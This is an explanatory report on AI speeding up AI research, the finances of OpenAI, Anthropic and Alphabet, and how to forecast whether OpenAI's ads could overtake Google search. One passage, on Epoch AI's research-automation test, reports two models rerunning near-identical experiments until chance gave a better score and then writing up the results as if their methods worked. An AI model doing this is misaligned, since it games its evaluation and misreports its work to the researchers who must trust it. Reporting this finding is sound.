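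According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

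The estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times with other labs' models included. Anthropic may have been pulling away from its rivals, but some of its speed may also have come from catching up, which is usually easier than moving ahead. In November 2025 its best public model scored 149.9 on Epoch's index, behind Google's 153.5.

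The evidence is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, part of Anthropic's lead comes from methods that rivals could copy once they learned about them.

OpenAI has a similar loop. AI agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours its research staff work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for the smaller model Luna by itself. The 3.1 figure measures effort rather than progress, since agents can work long hours without achieving much, but it suggests that Anthropic isn't the only lab getting faster.

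*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do such research without human help. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to have been trained on it. Each model got 3,000 hours on AI processors and no internet access. It had to devise a new training method, program it, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

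GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, which would have been 35% if Epoch had ignored the extra time Sol's method took. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, then wrote up the results as if their methods had worked, so a researcher would have had to check everything.

The human-written paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Neither matched the paper, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult for them. Epoch tested only one research problem, and the models are improving quickly.

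The METR and Epoch results are compatible because AI can double a lab's speed when human researchers choose the questions and check the answers, but still fail when it has to do the whole job. METR's evidence also came mostly from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project said that METR's report was the main reason they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November was under 4%. The model may have been too cautious, or METR's estimate may be too high.

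The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has progressed rapidly in mathematics. However, a computer can check a proof in minutes, while an idea for training a model may need weeks of expensive experiments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing and real-world data among the possible bottlenecks.

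The researcher Ege Erdil expects a slower change. In a debate that Patel published in late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

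If Erdil is right, rivals will have many years to keep catching up, as they have done since 2023. If Patel is right, a lab that automates research a few months before the others could gain a large lead. But even a lab with unlimited AI researchers would need processors for their experiments, so the advantage might go to whichever lab had the most computing power. Google designs its own processors, which gives it a good chance of gaining that advantage even if OpenAI or Anthropic automates research first.

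### Losses and the money to cover them

The table shows results for the third quarter of 2026. The figures for OpenAI come from press reports of documents and from people who knew its results. Adjusted results leave out some costs, most often the shares a company gives its staff.

| | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.58 billion | $40.58 billion profit | |
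| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion loss | about $2.5 billion profit |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | $13.5 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |

OpenAI's adjusted loss was 109% of its revenue, down from 150% in the second quarter, but the loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, so adjusted costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion. In Korinek and Vipra's account, a developer's costs should rise by less than its revenue because it has already paid for training. OpenAI's costs rose by more because it has to keep spending on new models and on computing for its users.

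OpenAI has therefore needed investors' money to keep paying its bills. According to Landymore, it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. That would cover a little over five months of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought in September.

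Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Its listing in November, the largest ever, raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It sold only about a twentieth of the company to raise nearly as much as Alphabet earns in operating profit in two quarters.

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it raised. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put its future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, or a little over four years if revenue triples. If revenue levels off as OpenAI's did, Anthropic may have to renegotiate its contracts or raise much more money.

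Renting computing already affects Anthropic's profits. The company had an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares.

Alphabet's quarterly operating profit was larger than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly four times OpenAI's adjusted loss. Alphabet can pay for years of unprofitable AI search without raising money from investors. Operating profit overstates its spare cash, though, because a company records the cost of a data centre over several years but pays for it much sooner. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

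### What the incumbents earn if a challenger wins

Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in an interview that about a third of the AI computing capacity due to come online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that other companies build much of it and rent it to them. Data centre owners get paid before the labs make a profit.

Suppose a lab earns $100 from its customers and spends $60 of it on rented computing. In the third quarter, Google Cloud kept about 36 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. At that margin, the owner of the data centre would earn about $22 from the lab's $100, even if the lab itself lost money. If the lab made a profit of $10, an investor with a 15% stake would be entitled to only $1.50. The stake could still be worth a lot, because its price reflects the profits investors expect in later years.

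Microsoft is the incumbent most closely tied to OpenAI. It had invested about $11 billion by 2024 and held about 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in June 2026, a 27% stake would have been worth about $230 billion, less any reduction from new shares sold since the reorganisation. In November 2025, Microsoft also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. If AI agents reduce sales of Microsoft's office software, these investments and cloud contracts would make up for some of the loss.

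Amazon's position depends more on Anthropic. Amazon's stake was worth $74.2 billion in April 2026. Anthropic's valuation has almost quadrupled since then, so the stake is probably worth well over $200 billion now, even after allowing for new shares. Amazon also earns income from Anthropic's long-term cloud contract, so it has profited from a leading model without having one of its own.

Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and supplies it with processors. Google held 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights, according to court filings reported by the New York Times in March 2025. That October, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPU chips.

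Paper gains on stakes in AI labs can disappear quickly. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua. The loss and gain cover all of Alphabet's shareholdings, not just Anthropic. Its net income fell 24% even though operating income rose 30%. Companies that both rent computing to the labs and own shares in them could lose twice, because a lab that ran out of money would stop paying rent just as its shares collapsed.

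Google's investments protect it less well in search than in business software. If OpenAI took a tenth of Google's search revenue, Google would lose about $6.3 billion a quarter, and nearly as much profit if its costs stayed the same. To earn $6.3 billion in profit from cloud computing at its current margin, Google would need about $17.5 billion more cloud revenue a quarter, slightly more than the $15.6 billion it added over the past year. Its stake in Anthropic would help little, because the searches would go to OpenAI.

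## How forecasts of this contest have fared, and how to make one

Some forecasters have expected chatbots to quickly take far more than a tenth of Google's search business, and a few of their deadlines have now been reached.

### Forecasts that have come due

On 19 February 2024 the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 because people would turn to chatbots and other AI assistants. Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024) reports that only a fifth of search marketers in a poll that week expected volume to stay the same.

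In *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?*, Kantrowitz asked Alan Antin, the Gartner vice-president behind the forecast, where the number came from. "Just through internal debate," Antin said, adding that the first number had been higher. His team had considered events that could pull searches away from Google, such as Apple building a chatbot into the iPhone, and assigned them rough probabilities. He accepted that the 100 million people then using ChatGPT couldn't cause such a fall by themselves.

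This way of forecasting can produce a number that matches none of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an even chance that Apple acts and halves Google's searches, and an even chance that nothing happens. The average is a 25% fall, but the actual fall would be either 50% or zero. Readers who saw only the average couldn't tell how much it depended on Apple.

The forecast was wrong. Google's queries rose, and in October 2026 Pichai reported their fastest growth in five years. Yet ChatGPT did much better than Antin had assumed, and its audience grew to more than twelve times its early 2024 size. In the interview, Kantrowitz had questioned the forecast's weak point, the assumption that each chatbot question replaces a search.

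Nobody can say exactly how wrong the forecast was, because Gartner didn't name a source for search volume. Antin used an outside estimate of more than 8 billion searches a day, while Google's later figure works out to 13.7 billion. That is a rise of about 70%, but much of it could come from the change of source. The word "traditional" is also vague. Antin said that using Perplexity would count as replacing traditional search, so a question typed into Google's AI Mode might count as well. By January 2026, Gartner (2026) described AI tools as "far from replacing traditional channels", after a survey in which only about a third of American consumers thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new.

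The marketing agency Seer Interactive made the opposite forecast before Google launched AI Overviews, arguing that ChatGPT would not kill Google. Developers improve language models with feedback from people, and Google had the most visited website in the world, so the agency thought no competitor could collect as much feedback. Google has kept its lead in search, but OpenAI gained 1.2 billion weekly users to learn from, so the agency's reasoning held up less well than its conclusion. The forecast's author later credited Google's position mostly to people's habits, which agrees with what Allcott and colleagues found about inattention.

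OpenAI's own forecast for 2026 has failed too. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gave the company's goal as $2.5 billion in advertising revenue this year, and Digiday gave it as $2 billion. Ads are on course to bring in a little under $1 billion, less than half of either figure. Such forecasts tend to be optimistic because companies give them to investors partly to raise money.

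This miss can look like a success because a $3 billion run rate after Cyber Monday is higher than the $2.5 billion target. But PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did* describes the target as revenue booked over the full year, a level Google's ad business took roughly four years to reach. When the run rate passed $1 billion in August, the principal analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) already thought the target nearly impossible.

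None of these forecasters gave a probability, so nobody can score their confidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Giving Gartner's 25% fall a 90% chance would have scored 0.81, and giving it a 20% chance would have scored 0.04.

### Forecasts still open

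In November 2025, Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Clear 60%* (2025) repeated a claim by Alex Halliday, the chief executive of AirOps, that ChatGPT was on pace to pass Google's search volume by 2027. The evidence was ChatGPT's 2.5 billion queries a day. Xponent21 advises companies on how to appear in AI answers, so it had a reason to favor the claim.

If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, the forecast has less than four weeks left. If it means by the end of 2027, ChatGPT would have to more than triple its volume in about a year, from roughly 4.3 billion prompts a day to match Google's 13.7 billion searches. At the 2025 rate of prompts per person, that would take about 3.8 billion weekly users, and OpenAI is planning for 2.75 billion in 2030. Google's volume is also growing, and many ChatGPT prompts have nothing to do with search.

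Other forecasters chose later dates. According to PPC Land, the growth adviser Kevin Indig suggested in June 2025 that ChatGPT could pass Google's search traffic by 2030. The same month, Semrush forecast that AI search might bring more visitors than traditional search by early 2028, but only to pages about digital marketing and related topics. That could happen sooner if Google made AI Mode its default, so the forecast could come true because Google succeeded.

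EMARKETER's *Google Will Take OpenAI's Chatbot Crown in Early 2027* (2026) points the other way. The estimate draws on surveys, web traffic and past trends, and excludes use of ChatGPT inside other companies' products, such as Bing and Snapchat. Much depends on whether AI Mode's more than one billion monthly users count as chatbot users. Gartner (2025) also has a second forecast pending, that AI assistants will reduce mobile app use by 25% by 2027. Like the first, it cannot be scored without a named data source.

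Forecasts of advertising revenue in 2030 are easier to check, but they cover different things.

| Source | What the forecast covers | 2030 amount |
|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER | Ads in all AI chatbots, United States only | $5.41 billion |
| Mark Mahaney, stock analyst | OpenAI's ads | $25 billion or more |
| WPP Media | All generative AI ads, worldwide | $100 billion |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's ads, worldwide | $100 billion |

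If the United States accounted for only a fifth of spending on chatbot ads, EMARKETER's figure would imply about $27 billion worldwide, and OpenAI would need nearly the whole market to reach Mahaney's $25 billion. Briefly's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030* quotes a note in which Mahaney based the forecast on ChatGPT's likely size and the record of other services that sell ads to people ready to buy. But Mahaney's forecast of several billion dollars for 2026 was too high.

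EMARKETER's forecasts are hard to reconcile. According to Digiday, the firm expects ChatGPT's annual revenue per user to reach $60 in 2030. At that rate, the $5.41 billion it forecasts would come from only 90 million people. Either relatively few Americans will see the ads, or the $60 includes other income.

### Building a forecast for 2030

A good forecast begins with a question that people with opposing predictions would settle the same way. "Will ChatGPT beat Google?" fails, since one person could point to users and another to profits. A better question is whether OpenAI's worldwide advertising revenue in calendar year 2030 will exceed the revenue Alphabet reports that year for "Search and other". It uses a full year's revenue rather than a run rate, and OpenAI will have to publish accounts if it lists its shares. The question also needs a rule for awkward cases, such as counting the answer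 as "no" if another company has bought OpenAI.

The next step is to estimate the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Earlier platform entries suggested about a one in ten chance that a well-funded challenger takes an established leader's main business within a decade. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 4% over four years.

From a normal pace of $2 billion a year, OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to more than triple every year for four years to match the $253 billion a year that Google's search segment earns now.

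Breaking the event into conditions shows where the difficulty lies. The percentages below are illustrative guesses, each made on the assumption that the conditions above it have been met.

| Condition | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Funding lasts: OpenAI can keep investing through 2030 | 75% | 75% |
| Users move: ChatGPT gets at least half as many commercial questions as Google | 30% | 22.5% |
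| Ads work: ChatGPT earns as much per commercial question as Google | 30% | 6.8% |
| Google fails to copy: it loses the rest of its revenue lead | 30% | 2.0% |

OpenAI's funding looks safer than its trouble completing a $20 billion round suggests. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source familiar with the company's finances who said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI could spend all of it and burned $45 billion a year, the money would last nearly three years, until late 2029. It would run out much sooner if losses kept growing, so the company will probably have to raise more.

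The 30% for users allows for four more years of growth, although nobody has yet measured a large drop in how much Google's users search overall. Visits from ChatGPT ads lead to a sale about a third as often as visits from Google ads, so the 30% for ads is generous on the evidence so far, though OpenAI's ad system is less than a year old.

The last condition is hard because Google has already copied much of ChatGPT. Its new Neon model has been gaining users among developers since late November, according to Forlini. But Rijo found $1.08 trillion in commitments in Alphabet's latest filing, some running past 2031, and a steep fall in search revenue would make them much harder to meet.

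Raising the chance that ads work from 30% to 60% doubles the estimate to 4%, while making the funding certain raises it only to 2.7%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study users, advertising and Google's response before OpenAI's funding.

The wording of the question matters more than any of these guesses. If the question were whether OpenAI will earn at least $25 billion from ads in 2030, Google would not have to fail, because OpenAI's advertising could grow beside Google's, as Amazon's did. With 2.75 billion users, OpenAI would need about $9 from each, compared with about $1.70 now. Multiplying probabilities of 75% for funding, 60% for the growth in users and 50% for reaching $9 per user gives about 22%, eleven times the probability under the original wording.

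### When the conditions are linked

The table works only if each percentage is the probability of that condition given that the ones above it are met. Many people estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, which is correct only if the conditions are independent.

Suppose a forecaster considers each condition alone and gives funding 75%, users 24%, ads 15% and Google's failure 10%. These guesses are consistent with the table, because ads are less likely to work if the users never arrive, and Google is much less likely to fail if OpenAI runs out of money. But multiplying the four guesses gives 0.27%, about one chance in 370, instead of one in 50.

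The conditions tend to come true together. More users give advertisers a reason to learn how to use ChatGPT's ads, and good advertising results make investors more willing to fund the next model. A single event could also make all of these conditions more likely. If OpenAI automated its research well before its rivals and built a much better assistant, it would attract users, advertisers and money more easily, and Google would struggle to catch up. A forecaster who thinks such a lead has a 10% chance should estimate the probability of the outcome with and without it, then average the two estimates with weights of 10% and 90%.

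Adding more conditions can also push the answer too low. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is only 11%, and people seldom give a step 98% even when that is accurate. A list of steps can also miss other routes to the same result, such as a court ban on Google's default payments, so the 2% needs checking against the base rate of 4%. Both figures are rough, and anything from 1% to 5% is reasonable.

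### Dates that should change the estimate

Several events in 2027 will give forecasters new evidence. The thresholds are judgements, set before the results so that nobody can reinterpret them later.

| When | What to check | Raises OpenAI's chances | Lowers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | ChatGPT's ad run rate after the holidays | Still near $3 billion | Below $2 billion |
| Early 2027 | Google's search revenue growth, 12% in the latest quarter | Below 8% | Back above 15% |
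| Early 2027 | Growth in Google's paid clicks, 8% in the latest quarter | Close to zero | Back above 11% |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI's stock market listing | Goes ahead near $1.25 trillion | Another delay |
| After February 2027 | OpenAI's first device | Tens of millions of buyers | Late, or few buyers |
| From July 2027 | Rival assistants on European Android phones | Many people switch from Gemini | Little change |
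| End of 2027 | ChatGPT's prompts per day, about 4.3 billion now | Above 8 billion | Below 6 billion |

The appeals court could rule in the American search case at almost any time after it hears the arguments. A ban on paying for defaults would help OpenAI somewhat, while overturning the monopoly finding would help Google.

A forecaster can decide how far a result should move the estimate by asking how much more likely that result would be if OpenAI were going to win than if it were not. Suppose search growth below 8% is three times as likely if OpenAI is going to win. The estimate starts at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying the odds by three gives 6 to 98, a probability of nearly 6%.

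If paid clicks also stopped growing in the same quarter, multiplying by three again, to about 16%, would largely count the same evidence twice, because revenue growth comes mostly from changes in clicks and prices. A result from a different part of the business, such as a successful OpenAI listing, would justify a larger change.
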